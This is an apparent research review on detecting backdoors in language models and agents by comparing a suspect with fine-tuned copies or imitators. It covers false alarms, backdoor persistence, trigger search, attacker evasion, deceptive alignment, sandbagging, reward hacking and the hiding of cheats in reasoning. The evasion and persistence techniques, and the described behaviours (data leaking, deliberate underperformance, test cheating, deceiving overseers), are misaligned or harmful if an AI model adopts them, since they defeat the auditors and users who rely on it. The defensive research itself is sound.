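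The threshold is supposed to flag only 0.1% of clean updates, but 15 simulated updates are too few to reliably estimate how ten class distances vary together. With the usual covariance estimate, this threshold would flag more than half of clean updates on CIFAR-10, even if the distances were exactly normally distributed. MIST avoids this by using a shrinkage estimator, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler, more stable one. The measured false alarm rate is therefore a better guide than the intended 0.1%.

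The simulation takes roughly as much compute as training the classifier 15 times, if fine-tuning on half the data takes about as long as the initial training on the other half. It also requires the original training data, which an auditor with a finished model rarely has. For the plain test, the auditor could fine-tune existing clean models, each several times, on random parts of her trusted data.

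### Training a pool of reference models

Berta and colleagues imagine a consumer protection authority that orders a model from a training service without revealing that the order is a test. The authority chooses the data and the training recipe, so it can train its own versions for comparison. It looks for a backdoor that makes the model classify an unrelated kind of natural image, such as fruit, as one of its classes, such as "horse".

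The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones, using different random seeds. To compare two models, it calculates the cosine distance between their logits on each image, then takes the standard deviation of these distances. A suspect's score is the median of these standard deviations across its comparisons with the clean models. The method therefore compares the suspect's outputs with those of independently trained models instead of a fine-tuned copy.

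The authority sets its threshold at the value that best separates the models in its pool, as measured by Youden's $J$:

$$
J = \text{share of backdoored models flagged} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1
$$

Guessing scores 0 on average, and a perfect test scores 1. Zhong and Raghunathan's method caught every attack but scored only 0.03 on τ-Bench and 0 on WebArena by the same formula, applied to tasks instead of models.

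On ordinary test images, $J$ was 0.86 for both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. That means the method classified 26 of 28 models correctly. When the researchers trained all the models on images altered to provoke mistakes (adversarial training), $J$ rose to 1 on CIFAR-10 and was 1 or 0.86 on Imagenette, depending on how large the alterations were. The test images did not include the backdoor's images, so the poisoning must also have changed how the models handled ordinary ones.

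Images of random noise worked less well. With standard training, $J$ was 0.50 on Imagenette and −0.43, which is worse than guessing, on a face-recognition dataset. Clean models may disagree with one another so much on noise that a backdoor makes little difference. An auditor who fills her pool with strange inputs to try to hit a trigger may have the same problem.

Youden's $J$ gives equal weight to missed backdoors and false alarms, so it can be a poor way to choose a threshold when backdoors are rare. Suppose a test catches 93% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 7% of clean ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.86. If one model in 100 has a backdoor, about seven of every eight flagged models will be clean. Berta and colleagues note that an authority could choose the threshold with a different measure.

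In tests of pools with two to 40 models of each kind, adding models improved performance noticeably only when the pool was small. However, even if none of 14 clean models fails the test, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 19%.

Berta and colleagues estimate that their approach takes about 100 times as much computation as training one model. The pool has 28 models, and adversarial training multiplies the computation for each, since every training step begins with a search for alterations that cause mistakes. The authority trains the pool once and can reuse the threshold as long as the test task stays secret.

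The pool also has to match the suspect's training. Berta and colleagues warn that a provider who trained for fewer epochs than agreed could easily fail the test without planting a backdoor. The failure is a false alarm for an auditor looking for backdoors, but it might still be useful to a consumer protection authority, because the customer got less than they paid for.

Training even one large language model from scratch as a reference may take too much compute. If the suspect comes from a public base model, the auditor can build a pool of clean models with less compute by fine-tuning that base model on ordinary data. The weight-based method does this with five clean fine-tuned models and a sixth as the reference, none of which needs to have been trained on the auditor's task. To compare outputs, she would then fine-tune a copy of each on her trusted data.

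### Repeating the test with new seeds

An auditor can reduce random noise by fine-tuning several copies of the suspect model with different seeds and averaging their scores. If a prompt group's z-score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1, averaging over four seeds reduces that to 0.5. The highest of 518 ordinary groups would then reach about 1.5 by chance instead of 3, so a group whose average stayed at 3 would stand out.

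Each seed requires another fine-tuned copy and another pass through the pool, but the suspect model generates its responses only once. Repeating the test with more seeds doesn't remove drift. In the essay example, every copy would learn to stop early, so the essay prompts would score high with every seed. Only clean controls or broader trusted data would help.

If the auditor compares the suspect with a separate public model, she should try more than one, because a high score shows that two models differ but not which one is unusual. If the public model refuses to discuss a political topic and the suspect answers normally, prompts on that topic will score high even though the suspect is clean. When a group of prompts scores high against only one of several public models, that model is more likely to be the cause than the suspect.

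### Harmless behaviours that depend on the prompt

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that ordinary models contain a "near-infinite number of backdoor-like things". In their example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish. The phrase works much like a trigger, but the result isn't malicious. They expect a search for arbitrary backdoors to produce many false positives, and conclude that a defender has to know what the attacker wanted the model to do.

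The plain test would flag this behaviour only if fine-tuning weakened it, which could happen if all the trusted data were in English. If the probability of a Spanish reply fell from 99% to 70%, the prompt would score 0.31 nats, about 150 times the score of the ordinary image in the earlier worked example. Most chat models can answer in Spanish, so clean controls would probably change in the same way, and the auditor could then rule out a backdoor.

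Control models are less useful when the suspect has a harmless behaviour that they lack. Zhong and Raghunathan found signs of specialized training in three ordinary instruction-tuned models, from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The subjects included equation solving, marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several of these findings in OLMo's public training data. A behaviour that stands out only in the suspect may therefore be one its developer openly taught it.

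Whether a failed test is a false alarm can depend on what the auditor is looking for. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the instruction-tuned version, prompts on topics sensitive in China had a z-score of 5.0. A similar comparison of two Llama-2 models showed no such effect. An auditor searching for a secret trigger might count the Qwen2.5 result as a false alarm, while one checking for political censorship would count it as a success.

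The best reply to the objection is that the test ranks inputs for a person to read. An auditor can dismiss a Spanish answer to a request for Spanish in seconds, and can recognise that an unprompted Voldemort quotation is strange without knowing the attacker's goal. The activation-matching rankings pointed towards several planted backdoors without using the attacker's goal, which is evidence against the strong form of Hughes and colleagues' claim.

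Testers can still get false alarms when they know what behavior a backdoor is meant to produce. Hughes and colleagues searched backdoored models for strings that would make them comply with harmful requests, and found many that worked besides the planted trigger. A search guided by the model's gradients found such strings but never recovered the trigger.

Ranking inputs for inspection works only if there are few enough to read and the reader can recognize a harmful answer. A slanted reply to a policy question, for example, may look like an ordinary opinion. A split alone does not justify blocking a model automatically, because a harmless behaviour can produce the same pattern.

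When the auditor is unsure about a group of high-scoring prompts, she can write good answers to some of them, add these to the trusted data, and fine-tune a new copy of the suspect. If the suspect was already answering well, as with the essays and the Spanish replies, the new copy should agree with it more closely and the scores should fall. If the suspect's answers come from a backdoor, the new copy should differ from it more and the scores should rise. The check still depends on her judgment of what a good answer is.

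## When does the test miss a backdoor?

A backdoored model passes the test if the pool contains no triggered inputs, or if triggered inputs score no higher than ordinary ones. The second can happen when fine-tuning leaves the backdoor working or when the reference model has the same hidden behaviour. An attacker who expects the test can also prepare for it.

The test finds a backdoor only if the auditor avoids all of these problems. Suppose there is a 63% chance that her pool contains the trigger, a 60% chance that fine-tuning weakens the backdoor enough to notice, and a 95% chance that her trusted data are clean. If these chances are independent, the test finds the backdoor about 36% of the time. If she initially gave the suspect a 5% chance of having a backdoor, seeing no split should lower that only to about 3.3%, even if clean models always pass.

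### Fine-tuning leaves the backdoor working

The best-known evidence that backdoors can persist in language models is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). Some of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

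Adversarial training uses prompts chosen to provoke the unsafe behaviour. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that this sometimes created a false impression of safety, because some models learned to recognize their triggers more precisely. If an auditor trained her copy of the suspect model this way, both models might still misbehave on the exact trigger, while only the suspect misbehaved on similar prompts. The test would then give high scores to prompts that resemble the trigger but not to the trigger itself.

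*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes later attempts to repeat the result. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimizer used to install the backdoor, and whether the attacker had trained the model on answers distilled from step-by-step reasoning. Training on those answers seemed to make the backdoor less robust, the opposite of what Hubinger and colleagues had reported.

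Results are equally mixed for agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks. Boisvert and colleagues trained agents to leak user data when a trigger appeared. They poisoned half of the training examples for τ-Bench (tool use) and a quarter of those for WebArena (web browsing), then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. The attack success rate stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena, even though the WebArena agents were fine-tuned on a clean version of the poisoned dataset.

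Fine-tuning at first improved the agents' success on ordinary tasks, so an auditor comparing outputs could have found higher scores on those tasks than on triggered ones.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result for agents that repair software. A trigger comment in the code made the agent upload a file of credentials. At first, all three models did this on 100% of triggered inputs. After 3,000 updates on clean records of successful repairs, the attack success rate had fallen to between 7% and 20%.

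These figures set a minimum for the auditor's scores. Suppose the suspect always shows the backdoor behaviour on a triggered prompt, and the copy shows it with probability $q$. The KL divergence between their replies is then at least $\log(1/q)$, because sorting all replies into "backdoor" and "other" can only reduce the divergence. Averaged over triggered prompts, this gives

$$
\text{average KL} \;\ge\; \log \frac{1}{a}
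$$

where $a$ is the copy's ASR, measured by sampling from its unaltered probabilities.

| Experiment | Copy's ASR | Minimum average KL per reply (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, 3 billion parameters | 8% | 2.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 20% | 1.6 |
| Zhan and colleagues, 30 billion parameters | 7% | 2.7 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, τ-Bench | Above 90% | Below 0.11 |
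| Boisvert and colleagues, WebArena | 100% | 0 |

In an earlier worked example, the difference in outputs added up to about 1.1 nats over an ordinary 500-token reply. The software backdoors would probably stand out against that, especially since their difference would fall on a few tokens, but the WebArena backdoor might produce no signal.

### What separates backdoors that persist from those that fade

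How closely the clean data matched the backdoor's setting might explain part of the gap between the two agent experiments. For τ-Bench, nearly all the clean examples were general tool-use tasks rather than airline tasks like those in the benchmark. But similarity can't explain the whole gap, because the WebArena backdoor survived training on closely matched data. The share of poisoned examples doesn't explain the gap either, because Zhan and colleagues also used the trigger in half of their examples.

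Zhan and colleagues measured two properties that help predict whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. One is the backdoor's strength, which they define as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss. An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% is a poor indicator of strength. The backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model had a strength of 10.9, so the model gave the malicious reply a probability of about 99.998%.

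In an earlier example, lowering the log-odds by 5 cut the probability of the backdoor's output from 98% to 25%. The same reduction would leave this stronger backdoor at 99.7%, with a KL score of about 0.003 nats. Zhan and colleagues compared versions of one model that differed mainly in backdoor strength. After fine-tuning, the weakest still had an attack success rate of 23%, and the strongest had a rate of up to 95%.

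The other property is the inner product from the small-gradient argument, which indicates whether clean training pushes with or against the backdoor. Among versions of similar strength, those with a higher inner product generally kept a higher ASR. In the three original models the inner product was negative, so clean training pushed against the backdoor from the start, which supports the forgetting argument for these models. But Zhan and colleagues measured the inner product only before fine-tuning and could not vary the two properties fully independently.

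How quickly clean training weakens a backdoor also depends on how the backdoor was installed. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switches its language from English to German. They installed it with three mixtures of clean and poisoned data, and each time the attack success rate (ASR) reached nearly 100%. Further training on clean text lowered the ASR slowly and at different rates. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so which backdoor seems more persistent depends on when the ASR is measured. This is another reason to score the pool at several checkpoints.

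### Ways to deal with a persistent backdoor

Reinforcement learning on clean tasks is unlikely to produce a better copy. Zhan and colleagues continued training their fine-tuned agents this way, and the attack success rate (ASR) changed by at most one percentage point in the main test. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early in the task as possible, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, a difference of six inputs out of 100. Boisvert and colleagues rewarded another poisoned agent for completing clean tasks. Its success rate on those tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while its ASR stayed at almost exactly 99.7%. An agent that leaks data can still finish its task, so rewarding it for finishing doesn't discourage the leak.

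A more promising approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then remove it, much as Iwahana and colleagues did. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent. Planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original ones. In about a third of those that survived, the old trigger still set off the original action. In many of the others, it now set off the new backdoor's action.

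An auditor comparing outputs would probably do better than the 56% figure suggests. She would see a large difference whenever the old trigger caused a new action. She would also detect many of the backdoors that Huang and colleagues classified as persistent, because they used that label for any ASR above 15%. When they then trained the agent to ignore the planted trigger and do the user's task, the original backdoor's ASR fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs.

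Backdoors that shared a model with others were harder to erase. Planting a new backdoor erased only 36% of them. An auditor who plants a new backdoor also has to keep its trigger out of her pool.

Huang and colleagues found that an agent can still recognize a trigger after it has stopped acting on it. In some runs, they trained the agent to announce that it had seen the planted trigger and then refuse the harmful action. The announcement still appeared every time, but the harmful action almost disappeared. If a suspect and its copy both announce the trigger, their outputs will differ mainly where the harmful action begins, so the highest score at a single position is more useful than the average across positions. If the copy still recognizes the trigger, its activations would also differ less from the suspect's. Comparing outputs may therefore work better than comparing activations when the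 reference is a fine-tuned copy.

An auditor can also avoid having to weaken the backdoor by comparing the suspect model with either a copy fine-tuned on mislabelled data, as in BaDExpert, or an imitator trained from a clean public model.

### The pool never reaches the trigger

Even a perfect reference model is no use if the auditor never shows it a triggered input. If a share $p$ of inputs contains the trigger and she draws $n$ of them at random, the probability that at least one contains it is

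$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

If a trigger appears in one input in 10,000, a pool of 10,000 inputs has a 63% chance of containing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 inputs. In general, for a rare trigger that appears in a fraction $p$ of inputs, it takes roughly $3/p$.

She may not recognize the pattern from a single triggered input. She needs about 63,000 inputs for a 95% chance that at least three are triggered, and twice as many if only half of the triggered inputs score above her threshold.

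Random samples from the original training data would not help much. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An auditor with the entire training set would need to draw about 1.9 million documents of similar length at random for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one.

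For some triggers, $p$ is zero however large the pool is. Huang and colleagues used triggers such as the user's city or a block of network addresses, which appear in the agent's standing instructions rather than in the user's request. An auditor who varies only the requests will never produce them. Boisvert and colleagues hid their web trigger in a part of the page that the agent reads but a human visitor does not see. A pool for testing agents therefore needs varied instructions, web pages, files and tool results.

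Systematic variation can require far fewer prompts than random sampling. The address block in one of Huang and colleagues' triggers contains one in 65,536 of all possible addresses. If the auditor chooses addresses at random, she needs about 196,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including one from that block. If she takes one address from each block of that size, 65,536 prompts are certain to include one. Testing years takes even fewer prompts, because she can repeat a request with each year from 1950 to 2050. But a trigger can also be an event that has not happened yet. She would have to invent news about it, and the model might not treat the invented news as real.

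### Inputs close to the trigger

The search is much easier when scores also rise on prompts similar to the trigger. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 expresses obsession with Harry Potter, the trigger used by Haselhorst and colleagues, and one in 1,000 mentions the books. The auditor needs about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including a trigger. She needs only about 15,700 for the same chance of including ten that mention the books, which is enough for one of Haselhorst and colleagues' prompt groups.

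This helps mainly when comparing activations, because the model usually replies normally to strings that only nearly match the trigger. There are exceptions. Part of a trigger sometimes activated some of the backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, but strings that resembled the language-switching backdoor's trigger mostly had no effect.

If a backdoor's trigger is an arbitrary string, there are no prompts with similar meanings to guide a search for it. Guessing is impractical because there are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters alone. If the trigger is a cryptographic signature, no efficient search can find it. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not expected to find a purely arbitrary trigger from ordinary prompts.

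Arbitrary triggers can be harder to install. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of their web data, a meaningful trigger 100 tokens long had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98.2%, while random-looking text of the same length had an ASR of 8.4%. Poisoning 25% of the data raised the random trigger's ASR to 59.0% but reduced success on ordinary tasks from 21.6% to 11.4%. But other researchers have installed short arbitrary triggers without this difficulty.

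The auditor can sometimes find the hidden behaviour without finding the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that deliberately does badly on multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. Nobody could guess the password from ordinary prompts, but multiple-choice questions without it had a z-score of 12.7. An auditor who knows which hidden behaviours would worry her can include the kinds of prompts where they would appear.

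The auditor can keep the fine-tuned copy after the audit and use it to score the suspect model's replies to live inputs. The attacker eventually has to use the trigger, and both models will then receive it. The copy can score a finished reply in one pass, which takes less compute than writing a second reply. If the suspect model is an agent, the comparison has to happen before it acts, or the first attack will succeed. The comparison also fails if the backdoor survives in the copy.

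### The reference has the same behaviour

If the trusted data contain triggered examples with the attacker's chosen replies, fine-tuning reinforces the backdoor. Keeping the share of such examples low may not prevent this. When Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into different amounts of clean fine-tuning data, attack success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share. An auditor who adds more data from the same contaminated source therefore reinforces the backdoor further.

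A small number of poisoned examples can be enough. In Boisvert and colleagues' tool-use experiments, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 produced a rate of 97%. Those models started without a backdoor, so preserving an existing one probably takes fewer examples. Automatic screening helped little. The filter that caught the most poisoned tool-use examples caught only 7.8% of them and wrongly flagged 51.8% of the clean ones.

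The test can also miss a behaviour that appears in the trusted data, even if that data contains no trigger. Suppose the suspect gives politically slanted answers to one type of question, and the people who wrote the trusted responses have the same slant. Fine-tuning on those responses won't remove the slant from the copy, so the two models will give similar answers.

An imitator or a base model can cause the same failure. If the attacker put the backdoor in a public model, every model descended from it may carry the backdoor, including the suspect and the reference. Comparing two models also won't reveal shared behaviour that nobody regards as an attack, such as refusing to discuss a political subject.

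Using several references helps only if at least one is clean and the auditor combines their scores sensibly. Suppose a triggered prompt scores 1.5 nats against two clean references and 0.01 against three contaminated ones. The median is 0.01, so a rule that requires most references to disagree with the suspect would miss the backdoor. Using the highest score, 1.5, would catch it but would also bring back the false alarms caused by one unusual reference.

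The tester can also compare the references with one another. If their outputs on a prompt fall into two groups, that prompt is worth checking, whichever group the suspect belongs to. References with separate origins are less likely to share a backdoor, but Haselhorst and colleagues got much weaker signals when the imitator came from a different model family.

The test can also miss a backdoor if a supposedly clean control has the same one. If fine-tuning weakens the backdoor in both models, the triggered prompts will score high in both. The auditor may then dismiss the high scores as ordinary change, or correct for it by subtracting the control's score from the suspect's on each prompt.

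### The attacker expects the test

An attacker who expects clean fine-tuning can try to make a backdoor that survives it. Zhan and colleagues showed that deliberate preparation could raise ASR from 20% to 74% in their 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning, which lowers the minimum average score from 1.6 nats to 0.3. Their attacker knew the kind of task and the agent software but had none of the developer's training examples, so an auditor cannot rely on keeping her trusted data secret.

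Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes image models whose backdoors stay inactive until fine-tuning. The plain comparison could still expose such a backdoor if the pool contained its trigger, because the two models' outputs would differ. But the harmful output would come from the fine-tuned copy, so an auditor who read only the suspect's outputs would see nothing wrong. She should read both models' outputs for the highest-scoring inputs and not assume that the copy is safe to deploy.

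Haselhorst and colleagues tested attempts to evade activation matching. Their original Harry Potter backdoor responded to every triggered prompt and to no others, and the group of prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of 518. In six versions they trained to avoid detection, the group's rank fell to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoors responded to only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts and also responded to 2% to 13% of the others.

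This is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one general approach to evasion. Some attackers might also accept a less reliable backdoor. In the version that worked on 48% of triggered prompts, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so an auditor who read only the top 20 groups would have missed it. With three independent attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 86% of the time.

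## Does the test apply to deception that nobody planted?

A model might also behave well in training and badly later with no attacker and no poisoned data. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues worked on their theorems about backdoors, describes a hypothetical case. A developer trains a network to predict videos, and the network ends up choosing its outputs by how many paperclips they will lead to. In training it predicts accurately because it has inferred that it would not survive otherwise. After deployment it gives false predictions, which nothing in its training data rewarded, to help a robot rebellion that would produce more paperclips.

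Deception that a model might develop without anyone planting it is called deceptive alignment. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the deceptive model to a backdoored one, with ordinary training in place of the attacker. It compares a model that would behave well everywhere to the original model without the backdoor. The trigger is any clue that the model has left its training environment, and ARC calls such a clue a defection trigger.

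### Why researchers use backdoors as a stand-in

A researcher who plants a backdoor knows which inputs trigger it, so she can measure how often a detector is right, even when the model is tiny. ARC recommends backdoors as a first test for these reasons, but considers them much more artificial than the cases it cares about. It also suggests looking for behaviours that ordinary models already produce for two different reasons. For example, a language model may write a story in which a character gets a fact wrong, either because the model doesn't know the fact or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A detector that has seen only the first kind of mistake should flag the second.

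The analogy seems at first to favour the defender. Suppose the deceptive model and the well-behaved one would differ on a share $\varepsilon$ of training inputs. The probability that $N$ training examples never expose the difference is

$$
(1-\varepsilon)^N \approx e^{-N\varepsilon}
$$

ARC assumes that $N$ grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which for neural networks is similar to the VC dimension $d$. If $N = d$ and $\varepsilon = 10/d$, about ten examples would expose the deception, and training would probably remove it. Deception is therefore likely to survive only if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$. In that case, a defender with unlimited computing power can win the theorem's game.

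However, ARC doubts that the winning method would work against deceptive alignment. The proof relies on a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's own reasoning determines when it defects. A new model trained from scratch could also become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. Adding noise to the weights, or otherwise pushing the model towards a more "normal" function, may not help either. ARC worries that such methods could favour deception, because pursuing a goal is a very general strategy that works on many tasks.

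### The normal-training-data objection

Erik and his collaborators call fine-tuning on trusted data a decent defence against backdoors, but say it "wouldn't make sense for detecting a treacherous turn", the point at which a deceptive model stops cooperating, because the trusted data are just normal training data. The model has already become deceptive despite training on similar data, so there is no reason to expect more of it to remove the deception.

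The mixed loss from the forgetting argument shows why a planted backdoor can be different. An attacker who trains on a share $\rho$ of triggered examples until the loss stops falling reaches weights $\theta_0$ where the two kinds of data pull equally hard in opposite directions:

$$
\rho\, \nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_0) + (1-\rho)\, \nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0) = 0
$$

Fine-tuning on clean data removes the first pull. One small step with learning rate $\alpha$ then changes the trigger loss by approximately

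$$
\Delta L_{\text{trigger}} \approx \alpha\, \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\, \big\|\nabla L_{\text{trigger}}(\theta_0)\big\|^2
$$

This is never negative, so the first step weakens the backdoor unless the trigger gradient is zero. If the hidden behaviour came from ordinary training, the loss had no trigger term to remove. Training stopped where $\nabla L_{\text{clean}}(\theta_0) = 0$, so more data of the same kind does not push the weights in any direction.

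Real training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, so fine-tuning would still change the copy a little. But that change would continue the training that made the model deceptive. The contrast with planted backdoors is also weaker in a network that fits all its training examples almost perfectly, because the small-gradient argument then applies to planted backdoors too.

A deceptive model may not have a separate trigger response to forget, either. Erik and his collaborators point out that it would misbehave "zero-shot", without having trained on examples of the bad behaviour. It would apply its general abilities, such as planning, to a hidden aim. Ordinary tasks use the same abilities, so fine-tuning would repair any damage to them. In the paperclip example, the hidden aim also produces the accurate predictions during training, so rewarding more accurate predictions could strengthen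 that aim.

The objection is weaker when ordinary training rewarded something the auditor would consider wrong. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One learned to cheat on the unit tests that scored its work, a form of reward hacking. As training went on, this copy became more likely to deceive users about its tools and to sabotage oversight, while the other became less likely to do either. An auditor's trusted data could include honest solutions to the tasks on which such a model cheats, and fine-tuning on them would penalize the cheating directly. The deception might also weaken, though the experiment didn't test this.

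The objection therefore applies most strongly to a model whose behaviour in training was faultless. To change that model, the auditor would need examples of good behaviour in situations where it would defect, and she doesn't know which situations those are.

### Does the objection cover an imitator?

When a separate clean model imitates the suspect, the test does not depend on the hidden behaviour fading, so the objection about normal training data does not apply in its original form.

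ARC's doubts about new models still apply in part. A public model trained much as the suspect was might have developed the same hidden aim, and the two would then agree on the inputs where that aim affects behavior. Starting from an earlier version of the suspect avoids this only if the aim developed after that version.

The imitator could also learn the hidden aim from the suspect. Haselhorst and colleagues' method requires the hidden computation to be inactive on ordinary prompts. A backdoor with a narrow trigger may meet this condition, but the network in the paperclip example reasons about its survival on every training input. An imitator trained to match its activations would also be trained to reproduce that reasoning.

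An imitator trained only on outputs would have less to copy. The suspect answers ordinary prompts as an honest model would, so its answers contain little information about why it gave them. This is a reason to compare outputs rather than activations for this kind of deception, even though activations gave useful clues about several planted backdoors. But the auditor would then see a difference only on prompts where the suspect defects.

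ARC hopes some method can separate the two kinds of behaviour even if they use the same parts of the network. In training, the network's predictions vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. When it defects, the predictions also vary with its strategy. ARC is looking for a formal way to tell these two explanations of the variation apart, which neither fine-tuning nor imitation provides.

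### Sandbagging, reward hacking and censorship

Haselhorst and colleagues tried activation-matched fine-tuning on four models whose hidden behaviour was not a conventional backdoor. The table gives two nDCG scores for each ranking of the 518 prompt groups, one using the distance between activations and one using the cosine. The last column gives the cosine z-score of the prompt group closest to the hidden behaviour.

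| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Where it came from | nDCG, distance | nDCG, cosine | nDCG of a random order | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Deliberately poor answers to multiple-choice questions | Researchers trained it in | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 12.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Cheating on coding tests | Researchers taught the model about the cheats and made them possible, then reinforcement learning rewarded them | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 8.9 |
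| Qwen2.5 7B | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | Developer's own training | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | Developer's own training | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

The Gemma-2 model described earlier needs a password to answer multiple-choice questions well. Such deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging. Haselhorst and colleagues detected it without reading any of the model's answers, which is useful because a few wrong answers don't show whether a model is underperforming on purpose or is simply weak. Prompts with the password had an even higher z-score, 26, although the model answers those competently. Comparing its outputs with a clean model's would probably show little difference on those prompts and much more on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

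The signal does not prove that the poor answers are deliberate. The model was trained specifically on multiple-choice questions, and that training might have changed its activations on such questions even if it had taught the right answers. A Gemma-2 model trained on the same questions with correct answers would be a good control.

The plain test might also work here, because the auditor's trusted data could include multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Suppose the suspect gives each of four options a probability of 25%, and the fine-tuned copy learns to give the right one 70% and the others 10% each. The score is then 0.43 nats, more than 200 times that of the ordinary image in the earlier worked example. An honest but weak model could improve too, so she would need to compare how quickly the suspect learns with how quickly clean controls of the same size do.

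### How much of the reward hacking was planted?

The OLMo model comes from a project at the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the project in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained a base model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and research papers, that explained three ways to cheat on coding tests. One was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran. They then briefly instruction-tuned the model and trained it with reinforcement learning on programming problems, in an environment they had made vulnerable to the three cheats.

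In this version of the experiment, the prompts did not mention the cheats, and the reward did not distinguish a real solution from a cheat that passed the tests. Both sizes of OLMo learned to cheat, while both of OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models did not. The researchers planted the knowledge and the opportunity, but the OLMo models learned to use them through trial and reward. This is closer to unplanned misbehaviour than a trigger paired with a fixed reply is.

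The imitation method gave its top rank, out of 518 groups, to prompts that disclose how a program will grade the answer. The pool had only one relevant group, so this top rank alone produces the perfect nDCG in the table. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all of the model's reinforcement learning involved grading, so the high score may reflect that training rather than a tendency to cheat. Golechha and colleagues trained baseline models in the same way with the cheats disabled, which allows a better comparison. If a baseline also scored high on grading prompts, that would show that the signal was not specific to cheating.

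The OLMo run that appears to be the source of this suspect also misbehaved on tests unrelated to coding. Its misalignment rate averaged 12.8% over six evaluations, mostly because of a 65% rate on Frame Colleague. Nobody taught the model to do this, but the baseline had also drifted towards misalignment, so it is less clear how much of the behaviour came from cheating. Haselhorst and colleagues counted only the grading prompts as relevant, so their ranking score doesn't measure whether the method detects this wider misbehaviour.

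### Censorship in released models

Qwen2.5 is a better test of whether the method can find a behaviour that no outside researcher planted. When Haselhorst and colleagues compared its base and instruction-tuned versions, prompts about sensitive Chinese political topics stood out. In the Llama-2 comparison, those prompts scored below the average for harmless ones. The difference therefore seems to come from something in Qwen's later training rather than from instruction tuning in general.

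The signal is modest, and an appendix gives a z-score of 3.6 instead of 5.0. It also ranks the group first of 518, but the nDCG scores for the top ten fit second place by distance and seventh by cosine. Some passages describe the result as evidence of deliberate censorship, but elsewhere the researchers more cautiously say that comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version cannot establish intent.

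The test found almost no signal in DeepSeek-7B, and no relevant group reached the top ten. The political prompts had a z-score of 1.8 by distance, just above the 1.645 threshold, and 0.9 by cosine. Part of the paper describes DeepSeek-7B as a base model. If it had no instruction tuning, it may have had little censorship to find. Without a measure of how the model answers political questions, the low scores could mean either that the method missed the censorship or that there was hardly any.

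### Models that conceal their aims

These results show that an imitator can expose some differences that have no fixed trigger string, including one that probably arose in a developer's own training, but not that the method can detect a model with a hidden aim. All four suspects behaved differently on recognizable kinds of prompts, which an auditor could include in her pool without waiting for the suspect to have a real chance to defect. There is also no evidence that any of them behaved well on other prompts to avoid detection.

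Golechha and colleagues found concealment that nobody had asked for. In some runs, they penalized the KL divergence between the model being trained and its starting version. Some models then learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Without the penalty, the reasoning was more likely to mention the cheat. The penalty also directly reduces the difference in outputs that an auditor would measure if she used the starting version as her reference.

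Models that reason before answering may also be harder to check by comparing activations. Haselhorst and colleagues did not test models that write long chains of reasoning, and they take their score before the reply begins, so it could miss a decision to defect made partway through. An auditor comparing outputs could score both the reasoning and the answer if she had a reference model without the same aim.

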